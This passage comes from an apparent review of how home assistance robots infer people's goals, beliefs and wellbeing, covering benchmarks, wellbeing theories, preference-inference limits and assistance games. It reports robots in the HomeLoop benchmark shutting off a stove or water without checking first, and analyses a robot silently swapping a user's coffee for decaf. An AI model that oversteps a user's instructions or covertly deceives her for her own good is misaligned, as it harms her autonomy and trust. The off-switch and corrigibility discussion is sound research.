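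GAP is also a hybrid, since a language model names the goals and the particles track them. Patel and Chernova compared it with a robot that only prompted the same small model, gpt-4o-mini, to predict where the user would put things next. They tested both in simulated households that follow real people's routines, with another copy of the model playing a user who could accept what the robot did, undo it or move the object elsewhere. GAP saved the user a net 17.7% of her actions, while a robot with knowledge of the future would have saved 44.4%. The robot with plain prompting created extra work equal to 174.5% of what the user would have done with no robot, because she had to undo so many of its moves.

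That last figure depends as much on the simulated user as on the robot. With a scripted user who carried on with her routine and never undid anything, plain prompting saved 19.5% and GAP 30.8%. The model is also old and small. Still, the methods rank in the same order in both tests, and performance in both is lower than in earlier, easier evaluations. Two older programs scored above 0.6 out of 1 when researchers compared their predictions with fixed recordings, but below 0.3 once the user could react.

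### Learning what someone wants help with

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) combines a language model's suggestions with a small statistical model of one person. The robot learns by comparing the tasks she does herself with the tasks she hands over. Every 2.5 seconds, one vision-language model describes what she is doing. Another uses sampled moments to rate how much each task demands of her on 15 scales, including reaching overhead, bending down, grip strength and memory. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, then learns which demands are associated with her asking for help. It uses only the past seven days of data, so it can adapt if, for example, she hurts her back.

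When the user makes a vague request, the robot generates ten candidate tasks. It gives each one a relevance score, for how well it fits the situation and her recent activities, and a preference score between 0 and 1 from the regression. The robot multiplies the two scores and offers her the top two tasks as questions. A task with relevance 0.6 and preference 0.9 scores 0.54, so it beats a task with relevance 0.9 that she would rather do herself (preference 0.4), which scores 0.36. The preference score estimates whether she would want help with a task, while the relevance score covers what she is trying to get done. The product therefore differs in meaning from the numerator of Bayes' rule, which it resembles.

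The main test used videos of a person at home in three scenarios. In the first, she did jobs low down herself and asked the robot to handle anything high up. In the second she avoided bending down, and in the third she avoided lifting heavy things. At the end of each, she opened the washing machine, pressed some buttons and said "help me with the laundry". The robot most often offered to take a piece of clothing off the top of the dryer in the first scenario, pick a sock up from the floor in the second, and fetch the detergent in the third. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of its top two suggestions both matched the kind of job she usually gave the robot and helped to get the wash started.

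The regression contributed a lot to this. When Aliasghari and Nejat removed the preference score, in 7 of 10 trials of the first scenario neither of the top two suggestions involved reaching high, and in 6 of 10 trials of the third neither involved heavy lifting. The robot was also too slow, taking about a minute to produce its candidates. With less reasoning effort it took a little over 20 seconds, but the number of good trials fell to 25.

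These results show that the robot can pick up a pattern when the researchers make it very clear. The researchers also judged the suggestions themselves, and have yet to run a study comparing them with what users meant. Real habits may mislead the robot because people do things themselves for many reasons. Someone who is embarrassed about her bad knees may never ask for help with bending. PARAssist would then count every time she bends down in pain as a sign that she prefers to do it herself.

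### Tracking what the user believes

Actions depend on beliefs as well as goals. Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Handle The Truth?*, describe someone baking a cake who reaches for a container of salt, thinking that it holds sugar, because a flatmate has mixed up two containers that look alike. A robot that tracked only goals would have to conclude that she wants salt in her cake. If it also tracks beliefs, it has a better explanation: she wants a sweet cake and is wrong about the container. Inverse planning extends to this case if the robot scores pairs of goals and beliefs:

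P(g, b | a) ∝ P(a | g, b) × P(g) × P(b)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula assumes that what she wants does not depend on what she believes. Much of the evidence for b comes from what she has had a chance to see. A robot can keep one record of where things are and another of where she last saw them. If her flatmate moves the salt while she is out, the robot updates only the first record, and the second then shows where she wrongly believes the salt is.

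Suppose that in the coffee case her partner refilled the tin with decaffeinated coffee while she was out, and the robot is 90% sure that she hasn't noticed. If this is independent of her plans for the evening, the chance that she is mistakenly counting on the coffee to keep her awake is 0.63 × 0.9, or about 0.57. A robot that took her request literally would bring her a cup from the tin, and she would find out around eleven, when it failed to keep her awake. If she only wants something warm, the same cup is fine. So the robot has to consider her goal and her belief together to see whether the mistake matters.

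People's memories can be incomplete as well as wrong. Andriella, Falcone and Rossi (2025), in *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour by Mentalising User Intent and Beliefs*, studied this with a game of matching pairs. (This is Giovanni Falcone, not the Rino Falcone of delegation theory.) Their robot first decides whether to give no help or to name the column, the row or the exact card. It learned to make this decision beforehand by *Q-learning*, a form of trial and error, on simulated players with imperfect memories, and earned more reward for staying quiet unless the player was struggling. Separate hand-written rules then determine which card it hints at. If the player keeps turning over the shark, the robot assumes that she is looking for the other shark, points her towards it and says why.

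*Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (2024), a preprint, reports a test of this robot with 56 visitors to a technology fair. Half the visitors played with this robot, and half played with one that used the same Q-learning but gave random hints, without reasons, for the first card of each turn. Visitors with the first robot finished in an average of 55 moves and 159 seconds, compared with 58 moves and 187 seconds for the other group. They also followed 92% of its hints for the first card, compared with 86%, although it gave them less help overall.

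These differences are hard to attribute to theory of mind. Andriella and colleagues acknowledge that the better robot also explained itself more, which could account for some of the effect. They also tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Finally, the comparison robot gave random hints. A robot that only remembered the board and pointed to useful cards would probably have beaten it too, without any model of what the player had in mind.

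Hellou and colleagues tested whether people accept a correction from a robot that has correctly inferred their mistaken belief. Each of 98 participants watched an experimenter put three coloured balls into three boxes, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire while the experimenter swapped two of the balls. They then returned and worked with a Pepper robot to reconstruct a sequence of colours. The robot used a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked probability tables. Its seven variables included the participant's belief about the order of the balls, the real order, the ball they had just asked for, and their response to the robot. The robot told 50 of the participants that a ball had moved, and went along with the mistake for the other 48.

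Only 8 of the 50 accepted the correction. The two groups did not differ in how much they trusted the robot, how warm or competent they found it, or how well they thought it had understood their beliefs. Those who accepted the correction rated the robot higher for moral trustworthiness than those who refused, but eight people are too few to conclude much from, and people who already trusted robots may have been more likely to accept.

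Tracking beliefs was easy here, since everyone had seen the same arrangement and nobody had seen the swap. The refusals don't show that the robot did it badly. Refusing was quite reasonable, because participants had watched a person put the balls in the boxes, and a robot they had just met then told them the balls were elsewhere without saying how they had moved. Several said they trusted the experimenter more, or that a fuller explanation would have persuaded them. In a kitchen, a robot could at least invite the baker to check by tasting the salt.

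### How often current models find the unstated need

Researchers now test this with large sets of indirect requests. In household tests published in 2026, the best success rates are typically about half to three quarters, although the definition of success varies between tests.

*IntentionNav* (2026) comes closest to measuring the inference in isolation. It gives an agent requests such as "the room feels stuffy", and the agent has to work out which object would help, find it and stop there. Models identified the right object in 48.3% of episodes and stopped successfully in 24.9%. They did best when the request brought to mind a familiar event, and worse when it described a physical state or what an object can do.

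The grandmother's request comes from FullHome, a set of 400 household tasks that Li and colleagues built to test TaskGround. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the whole scene and the request and asked for actions, it met all the intended conditions in about 46% of the tasks scored only on the final result. With TaskGround, which makes the model write down the conditions first, it met them in 65% to 74%, depending on the simulator. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models would probably do better. But the same model gained 28 points in one of the simulators, which suggests that it often had the knowledge it needed and didn't apply it.

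Simply making a model reason in steps does not seem to work. In a *Robobench* (2025) trial on 100 episodes, frontier models did not consistently improve when they had to infer the user's hidden intent, then the relevant objects, then the desired state before answering. TaskGround also cuts the scene down to what is relevant, fills in missing steps from fixed rules and leaves the detailed actions to a separate program, so some of its gain must come from these parts. Training can also help. The robot in *IntentionVLA* (2025) succeeded on 48.3% of direct commands such as "Put the phone on the charger" and on 45% of hints such as "My phone is out of battery". Rival systems succeeded on less than 20% of the hints, even though their training data also included hints.

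Needs for information may be easier to spot. *AURA* (2026) tests an assistant on 100 questions whose literal wording hides a need, such as asking where something is when the person wants to know whether they can use it. On a scale from 0 to 1 for meeting the hidden need, literal answers scored 0.22, and an assistant that could look things up before answering scored 0.73. Adding an explicit step to infer the person's intent raised the score to 0.80, so most of the improvement came from letting the assistant gather more facts. Without a few worked examples in the prompt, the benefit of the extra step was too small to distinguish from chance.

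In *OmniSmartHome*, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the right device 95.3% of the time when the speaker named it, compared with 97.8% for people. When the speaker said something like "my room", the model was right 72.4% of the time and people 91.7%. A common error among the models that Jung and colleagues examined was to choose a device in the room where the speaker was standing, without looking up whose room was whose.

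In all these tests, the wording of the request at least hints that something is missing, but a robot at home often gets no such hint. In their editorial *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems*, Gurney, Hughes and colleagues (2025) point out that current AI systems mostly reason about other minds when told to, whereas people do it spontaneously.

In *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot gets an alert instead of a request and has to work out what, if anything, the resident needs. A smoke alarm might mean that a pan is about to catch fire, that it is already burning, that someone is frying dinner, or that the sensor is broken. The best of six models, Astra, scored 61.9% and fully succeeded on 12 of the 20 tasks in each of two runs. Across all the models, the robot failed more than twice as often by doing something it shouldn't have as by leaving out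 something necessary. Astra and two other models switched off the stove or the water before checking any cameras, even when nothing was wrong.

In the task with the overheating pan, the oil does not catch fire until 170 seconds after the alarm, so the robot has time to look before acting. One could defend the models because an interrupted dinner matters much less than a fire, but the robot interrupted the resident's dinner without finding out that she was at the stove and knew why the alarm was ringing.

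The score also depends on what the designers decided the resident would want. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) proposes that future benchmarks should start from real human needs, state them as people naturally would, and judge a robot by how useful the outcome is. In a prototype built this way, GPT-6-Astra could carry out the immediate step but leave the refrigerator open, even though almost everyone would want it closed without having to ask.

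## Working out interests and wellbeing the person has not considered

A robot can infer a person's goal from her behaviour because the goal helps to cause the behaviour, but an interest she has never thought about doesn't affect what she does. Suppose the woman who orders coffee at nine in the evening does so nearly every night, because she is writing a novel after work. The late coffee makes her sleep badly, but she blames her mattress when she wakes up tired. She would order the coffee whether or not it harmed her sleep, so a robot that only applies Bayes' rule to her orders learns nothing about the harm.

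Other things she does are more informative. If she buys a new mattress, she evidently wants to sleep better. To infer that coffee is working against this goal, the robot needs to know how caffeine affects sleep and have some evidence that it affects hers that way. Her interest here combines a goal she already has with a cause she has missed, and the robot can check both. The problem is harder if she doesn't mind being tired, because the robot can then claim that sleep is in her interest only by relying on some view of what makes a life go well.

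### Goals, functions and interests

Castelfranchi's article *For a science of layered mechanisms* (2014) traces how a goal becomes an intention. The person has to believe the goal is possible and won't come about without her, choose it over competing goals, and have at least a rough plan. If a belief supporting the goal changes, she may put the goal aside or drop it.

An interest does not depend on her beliefs in this way. *For a Science-oriented AI & not servant of the business*, cartabinaria's student notes on one of Castelfranchi's lectures, has the clearest wording, describing interests as "what is better for me and my goals". This covers both versions of the coffee case, since sleep might be better for the novelist's goals or simply better for her.

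Castelfranchi's article also separates goals from *functions*, the useful effects that explain why a behaviour persists. People eat because they are hungry, enjoy food or have the habit. Hardly anyone eats to get proteins and vitamins, whose effects scientists discovered only recently. Before that discovery, a robot could have watched people eat for years without finding any sign that they wanted vitamins, even though vitamins were in their interest.

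What a person does can also serve a function that isn't in their interest. Castelfranchi's example is the consumer, who keeps an economy going by buying things that marketing has taught him to need, and who would play this role badly if he understood it. A habit can therefore last for years because it benefits somebody else, so the robot can't assume that nightly coffee is good for the novelist just because she has kept it up for so long.

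Robot designers need to narrow the search for what might be good for a person. Cantucci and Falcone look for goals that the user "could reasonably have decided to achieve" and that the robot can foresee from its model of her. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2024) likewise tie a user's broader interests to her profile and mental states. This works well for sleep, which most tired people want more of, but less well for unusual people, because the robot may wrongly assume they share the interests common among people with their profile.

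### The tutelary role

Castelfranchi uses the term *tutelary role* for the role of someone who looks after another person's interests, such as a parent or teacher. According to the cartabinaria notes, the tutor looks after the person's good even when this conflicts with her current goals, and may help, push or oblige her. *A Theory of Tutelary Relationships* (Castelfranchi, 2023) develops this into a general account that covers both close personal relationships and politics.

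The book connects the role to the levels of help, since Castelfranchi counts over-help and critical help as tutelary. He also distinguishes between protecting a person from herself and protecting her from others, and between chronic tutelage and tutelage that emancipates. A robot that quietly swapped the novelist's coffee for decaf every night would be a chronic tutor, because she would sleep better only while she had the robot. If the robot instead showed her how the coffee affected her sleep, she could manage without its help.

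Castelfranchi prefers something like the second robot. In the lecture, he imagined a "life navigator" that would train him to understand why he was heading in a certain direction and whether he had the right information, rather than tell him to turn left or buy something. Such a tutor also gets better evidence, because the novelist can say what she thinks of the interest once she has considered it.

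A robot tutor is harder to assess than a robot that only carries out tasks, which its user can judge by whether it did what she wanted. A tutor that acts against her current goals needs some other standard of success.

### What the robot could aim at

Gabriel's six targets are candidates for that standard. He introduces most of them to fix a fault in the previous one.

If the robot follows the novelist's *instructions*, it brews the coffee. Gabriel warns that instructions can be taken too literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Following her *intentions* avoids this problem. She intends to stay awake and write, so if someone has filled the tin with decaf, the robot should open another packet. But Gabriel points out that intentions can be irrational or misinformed, and hers leaves out the harm to her sleep.

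Going by the novelist's *revealed preferences*, the robot would conclude that she prefers coffee to sleep. Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them because they don't know the effects, are addicted, or give too little weight to the future. They also adapt to bad conditions, and someone who has slept badly for twenty years may have stopped hoping for anything better. Gabriel also objects that choices provide reliable information only about situations people have faced. If nobody has ever offered the novelist a decent decaf, her past choices can't show whether she would like it.

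Her *informed preference* is what she would want if she were rational and knew what the coffee does. To estimate this, the robot has to correct the preferences it observes in her behaviour, not just report them. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that even a fully informed and instrumentally rational person could have any aim at all, including harming herself. Other philosophers hold that some aims are irrational in themselves, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass at the expense of health and relationships. Gabriel considers this idea too contested to build on.

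He therefore turns to the person's *interest or wellbeing*. He thinks people disagree about wellbeing less than one might expect, and that most would include health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. He also proposes a more modest use of wellbeing, as a rough boundary that AI systems should not cross. This requires much less knowledge than treating wellbeing as a goal to pursue. A robot can know that a fifth espresso is bad for someone with a heart condition without knowing how she should spend her evenings.

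Gabriel ends with moral *values*. He favours them partly because a moral principle can let users direct what happens within fixed limits, as in John Stuart Mill's rule that people may do as they wish unless they harm others.

For a home robot, informed preference seems the most practical of the six, because the robot can often tell the novelist what she doesn't know and ask what she wants, rather than simulate what she would want if she knew it. This doesn't settle cases where she can't take the information in, or where she does and the robot still judges that she is choosing badly.

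### Three theories of wellbeing

Suppose the robot tells the novelist about the caffeine. She believes it and still wants her coffee, because finishing the book matters more to her than feeling rested. Suppose also that the coffee makes her mornings miserable, and that with decaf her evenings would be nearly as pleasant but she would write less. Whether the coffee is good for her depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory about that.

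| Theory | What makes her life go well | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasant experience, and freedom from unpleasant experience | Decaf, because her days would be more enjoyable overall |
| Desire theory | Getting what she wants or, in another version, what she would want if informed | Coffee, because she most wants to finish the book and knows the cost |
| Objective list theory | Goods such as health, achievement, friendship and autonomy, whether or not she wants or enjoys them | A compromise, such as coffee at five and an earlier writing session, to protect both her health and the book |

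Before the robot told her what the coffee did, the two versions of desire theory could have led to different conclusions, because she wanted the coffee but might not have wanted it if she had known its effects. Now that she knows, both versions lead to the same conclusion.

The objective list does not clearly recommend one action, because health counts against the coffee, achievement and autonomy count for it, and the theory doesn't specify how to weigh them, so the robot's designer would have to choose. Hedonism avoids that difficulty, but it requires measuring how she feels over whole days, which the robot can't infer from what she pursues. *For a science of layered mechanisms* argues that pleasure mostly works as a signal for learning and is not what people usually aim at, and that reaching a goal often brings no pleasure at all. This claim about motivation doesn't refute hedonism about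 wellbeing, but it implies that she could work hard on a book that makes her unhappy.

Gabriel also discusses Amartya Sen's theory of *capabilities*, which asks what a person is really able to do and be. A robot following it might make sure that the novelist has good decaf in the cupboard and a free hour for writing earlier in the day, then leave the choice to her. *A Theory of Tutelary Relationships* treats Sen's theory as already tutelary, but objects that it supplies only outside resources and opportunities, not the beliefs and motivations people need to use them. For example, having decaf in the cupboard didn't help the novelist while she believed the mattress was the problem.

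### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Under a desire theory, the robot needs to know what the novelist really prefers. Without further assumptions, no record of her behaviour, however long, could show whether she cares more about the book than about sleep, or cares more about sleep and keeps making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

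The model of a person has three parts. Her *policy* π specifies what she does in every possible situation. Her *reward function* R measures how much she values each action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. Her *planner* p turns the reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π, and contains all her rationality, biases and blind spots. The robot observes only π and has to infer p and R from it.

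1. Suppose the robot already knows π completely. It can predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer won't help.
2. For every possible R, there is some p that produces π. The simplest example is a planner that ignores R and outputs π regardless. Her behaviour is therefore compatible with any preferences whatsoever.
3. The natural remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.
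4. Any pair that fits her behaviour also yields π, since the program only has to run p on R. So no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π. In one, she has no preferences and just acts. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does in each situation (R is 1 for that action and 0 for every other) and always takes the largest immediate reward. These pairs are therefore among the simplest available.
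5. Now take the sensible pair, whatever it is, and reverse both parts. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The reversed pair fits her behaviour equally well and takes only a little more code. According to this pair, she hates everything she seems to love and is consistently terrible at avoiding it.

The robot can do great harm if it chooses the wrong pair. Its regret is the value it loses compared with the best it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the robot does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

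The proof requires a programming language in which operations such as running a planner or reversing a sign take little code. This is a mild condition, although someone could contrive a language that makes the sensible pair trivially short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complex than absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even in one person over time, so any particular judgement adds information that π does not contain.

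Any designer would rule out the reversed pair, but only by relying on their own assumptions. The robot needs further assumptions to choose between two plausible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker, in which Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's confident bet. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite preferences. She may want to win Bob's money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident that he has the better hand.

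People nevertheless interpret one another all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make, and argue that a robot needs some too.

### Modelling the mistakes

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had already tried to supply such assumptions by writing known human errors into the model. Their motivating example is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program that treats each cigarette as the person's preferred choice, apart from random error, may predict this person very well and still misjudge what they value.

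Their model allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a benefit or harm at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. A larger k means a more impatient person. Suppose the novelist values the coffee at 4, and a bad night harms her by 10, which she feels half a day later. Measure d in half-days and let k = 2. At nine in the evening, the coffee counts for 4 and the bad night for 10/3, or about 3.3, so she drinks it. At nine that morning, the coffee was half a day away and counted for 4/3, or about 1.3, while the bad night was a day away and counted for 10/5, or 2, so she would have said no if the robot had asked her then.

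The robot can therefore check whether her choice about evening coffee changes during the day. If she values the evening more than the sleep, or has no idea that coffee affects her, she should make the same choice at breakfast as at nine in the evening. If she is giving in to temptation, she may choose differently at breakfast, or ask the robot to hide the tin. Evans and colleagues call people who foresee their own lapses *sophisticated*, and those who don't *naive*.

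They tested the model on short journeys around a simulated town. In one set of three journeys, a character went to a doughnut shop twice and once took a long detour to a vegetarian café, apparently to avoid passing the doughnuts. A model without discounting concluded that the character preferred doughnuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed, so both favoured the café only slightly. In another test, where the judges didn't know what the character knew, explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences ranked above temptation. A robot should probably start by suspecting that the novelist is missing a fact, as people often are.

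This approach is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann because it makes the assumptions they say are necessary. Evans and colleagues assume that people's errors come from a short list, plus noise, and that every value within certain limits is equally likely in advance. If the novelist drinks coffee for a reason not on the list, such as a headache she gets without it, the model will explain her behaviour by whichever listed error fits best. Evans and colleagues also use human judges as the standard for a correct inference, and say finding an alternative is a priority.

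The model also treats the undiscounted values as the person's real preferences. In the coffee example, this means putting what the woman wants at breakfast ahead of what she wants at nine in the evening. That is often reasonable, and she may agree. But she could also say that at breakfast she forgets how much the writing means to her, and the numbers don't show which of her two preferences is the mistaken one.

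### What the robot could use as evidence

The most direct evidence is what the user says on reflection. The robot can tell the novelist what it knows about caffeine, ask what she thinks, and ask again at another time of day. Her answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them in principle, but the robot can fairly safely assume that people usually mean what they say about their own lives. A more practical difficulty is that the answers are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions.

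Questions about particular choices may work better than general ones. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use when making choices, leaving out any that are merely a means to something else. With this definition, an interviewer can ask about a choice the person actually made. The robot could ask the novelist about the last night she stopped early and what mattered to her then. If she says she wanted to be good company at breakfast, the robot has learned of something she cares about that her coffee orders never revealed.

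The novelist's later regret or endorsement is also useful evidence, because by then she knows how things turned out. If she says on most mornings that she wishes she had gone to bed, the robot should give that considerable weight. But people who regret a choice at seven in the morning may be glad of it by the weekend, and someone may approve of switching to decaf only because she has got used to it. The robot may also have caused the approval. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how a system can show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the products, and naively conclude that they really like the products. A robot that praised the novelist every time she skipped coffee could make the same mistake, so it should give more weight to views she formed before it began to encourage her.

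Health and routine data can establish the factual part of the claim. A log might show that she sleeps an hour less after late coffee, but this alone proves little, because she probably orders it on nights when she plans to stay up anyway. With her agreement, the robot could serve regular or decaf at random for a few weeks without telling her which, then compare her sleep. That would be good evidence of how late coffee affects her sleep, but not of how much an hour of sleep is worth compared with a finished chapter.

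The University of New Hampshire's care robot prompts Brian Marquis to eat, drink and exercise. It mostly avoids inferring what is good for him, because judgements such as the value of exercise are built into the prompts. When it asks whether he wants to exercise now, his answer shows whether he is willing, not whether exercise benefits him. To find that out, the laboratory would need to compare something like his strength or mood with and without the prompts. The same applies to any companion robot sold as a way to improve people's habits. Even if users talk to it every day and follow its suggestions, the company may have no evidence that they are better off.

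### Reading emotion from the face, voice and body

Some designers hope to measure people's feelings directly. Cantucci and Falcone equip their museum visitor with sensors for this purpose, but have not tested whether the sensors would work.

A robot may misjudge a person's mood from her face. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Suppose the novelist is angry 5% of the time, scowls during 30% of those moments, and scowls during 10% of all others because she is thinking about her plot. Even if the robot's camera detects scowls perfectly, the probability that she is angry when she scowls is only 0.015/(0.015 + 0.095), or about 14%.

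A high accuracy score for emotion recognition can be misleading because researchers often test such systems on photographs of posed expressions, or against labels from other people who looked at the same faces. A system can match those labels almost perfectly without identifying what the person in the picture felt. To test whether a system recognizes what people feel, researchers have to ask them, preferably in the moment and in ordinary life.

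Signals from the body have a similar weakness. Erika Siegel and colleagues combined 202 laboratory studies in 2018 and did not find a distinct pattern of heart rate, sweating and similar responses for each emotion. Responses varied a great deal even within a single emotion. A fast pulse shows that the novelist's body is active, but she could be frightened, delighted or feeling the effects of caffeine. Her voice is ambiguous too, since people speak louder and faster both when they are excited and when they are angry.

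A robot that knows one person well can judge her wellbeing somewhat better by comparing her behaviour now with her past behaviour. If she normally hums while she writes and has been silent for a week, something has probably changed, and the robot has a reason to ask about it. The change alone doesn't show whether anything is wrong, or what the problem might be.

Even a perfect reading of the novelist's emotions would tell a robot only part of what it needs to know about her wellbeing. On hedonism, her wellbeing depends on how she feels in total over weeks, and a robot that is with her mostly in the evenings would see her at her happiest, with a fresh cup beside her, and miss her mornings at work. On a desire theory, her mood matters only as far as she cares about it. On an objective list theory, her wellbeing could fall as her health declines, even if she feels fine and the robot sees nothing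 wrong in her face.

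## Deciding whether to obey, change the plan or ask

A robot can't decide what to do from a person's probable goal alone, because some mistakes harm her much more than others. In the coffee example, the robot estimated a 0.63 probability that the woman wants to stay awake and work, and a 0.37 probability that she is drinking from habit. It can serve regular coffee as she asked, switch to decaf without telling her, or ask her first. The values below are invented and measure how well each option turns out for her.

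| Option | She wants to work | She drinks from habit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve regular coffee | 10 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Switch to decaf silently | −6 | 8 | −0.8 |
| Ask first | 9 | 7 | 8.3 |

The robot calculates an option's expected value by multiplying the option's value under each goal by the probability of that goal, then adding the results. For regular coffee this is 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 2, or about 7.1 with unrounded probabilities. The robot asks because asking has the highest expected value.

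The same method shows how sure the robot must be to act without asking. If p is the probability that she wants to work, regular coffee is worth 2 + 8p, silent decaf 8 − 14p and asking 7 + 2p. Regular coffee beats asking when 2 + 8p > 7 + 2p, which means p > 5/6, or about 0.83. Silent decaf beats asking when 8 − 14p > 7 + 2p, which means p < 1/16. Between those values, the robot should ask. It needs much stronger evidence to switch to decaf without asking than to serve regular coffee, because decaf leaves her 16 points worse off than the right drink if she wants to work, while regular coffee leaves her only 6 points worse off if she doesn't.

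If she is on the phone and the robot can't ask, it only has to compare the two drinks, and regular coffee is the better choice whenever p is above 0.27. So the robot may serve what she ordered even when it estimates that she probably isn't going to work.

Each value for asking is the value of the best drink for that goal, minus one point for interrupting her. This assumes that the robot gets a correct answer. If it misheard one answer in ten and brought the wrong drink, the value of asking would be about 7.0, slightly less than that of serving the coffee straight away.

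### Judgements behind the numbers

The most debatable number in the table is the 2 for regular coffee drunk from habit. She asked for coffee and would enjoy it, so a value this low makes sense only if the designer thinks a bad night outweighs most of the pleasure. If she knows what caffeine does to her and doesn't mind, the value should perhaps be 8, the same as for decaf. The robot would then do better to serve regular coffee than to ask, whatever the probability. With p at 0.63, it asks only if the designer sets this value below about 5.3. Whether the robot asks therefore depends on the designer's opinion about her sleep as well as the robot's inference about her goal.

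Silent decaf's score of 8 in the habit column ignores whether she knows about the switch. The robot would be deceiving her, and some people would object to that however well she slept. Even if the designer penalizes deception instead of forbidding it, a penalty of one point lowers the threshold for silent decaf to zero. The robot would then have to be certain that she wasn't working, and even then silent decaf would score no better than asking.

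A designer can avoid numbers by writing a fixed list of conditions for the robot to check in order, as Cantucci and Falcone do for their museum robot in *Autonomous Critical Help provided by an Artificial Agent*. But whoever orders the list still has to make these judgements, and other people may find it harder to see how much weight each one carries.

Some considerations should probably rule out a plan whatever its expected value. In their 2023 paper, Cantucci and Falcone describe a plan by its steps, its result, the preconditions for carrying it out and the constraints on it. In their example, a museum visitor feels hot and asks the robot for fresh air. The robot has to check whether it can reach and open the window, whether the museum forbids this, whether an open window would disturb other visitors, and whether the sill is so low that a small visitor could be in danger. A designer could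 have the robot reject any plan that endangers a child, and compare expected values only among the remaining plans.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this kind of problem a general form, which researchers now often call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot play on the same side, but only the person knows what counts as success:

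1. The game starts in some state s, with a parameter θ that fixes how much the person values each outcome. She knows θ. The robot knows only how probable each value of θ is.
2. At each step, both players see the current state and choose an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is her action and a_R is the robot's. Each also sees what the other did.
4. Their actions lead to a new state, with some randomness, and they play again. Later rewards count for less.

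The robot receives the same reward as the person, so it does best by learning what she values (θ), and it treats her request as evidence about this. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that watched people in the morning and adopted their reward function would try to get coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game tries to get coffee for the person.

The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and working alone she would make two, worth 1.02. But if the robot starts with every θ equally likely and assumes she is ignoring it, it learns from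 those two staples only that she prefers staples, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that recognizes that she is teaching it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The coffee drinker can give a similar hint by mentioning that she has to work. The hint helps only if the robot interprets it as she intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best solution assumes the person and the robot can coordinate perfectly in advance.

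How much a robot can infer from a request also depends on what the person would have said if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises this for games in which the robot sees the person's action before choosing its own. For example, the woman might ask for "strong coffee" on half the evenings when she works, and never on the others. A request for just "coffee" is then half as likely if she is working, so the posterior probability of work drops from 0.63 to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.14), or about 0.46.

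Other recent work makes the person and her goals more realistic. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a person sends the robot a message about her preferences, and the robot has to allow for her particular tastes and her particular tendency to make mistakes when it interprets the message. The basic version assumes that she can rank all her options, but a real person may have no settled view on whether a finished chapter is worth an hour of sleep, and then the robot can't discover one by asking. Most earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. A household robot's problem is closer to this large set of goals than to a choice between work and habit.

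Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to let people overrule it. Suppose it makes decaf but tells her so when it brings the cup. If she is drinking from habit, she keeps it, which is worth 8. If she has to work, she sends it back for regular coffee, and the wait lowers the value from 10 to perhaps 8. The expected value is 8 whatever the robot believes. This beats making decaf without telling her, unless the robot is certain that she isn't working, and it beats asking whenever p is below 0.5. The robot loses little by giving her a veto, because she uses it only when the change is wrong for her.

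*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes the same reasoning for an off-switch. If a robot is unsure what someone values and treats her decision to shut it down as evidence of those values, it can have good reason to leave the switch working. The paper also recommends that the robot stay uncertain about the person's condition and how she interprets the situation. This uncertainty matters for a care robot that infers someone's health from a few sensors.

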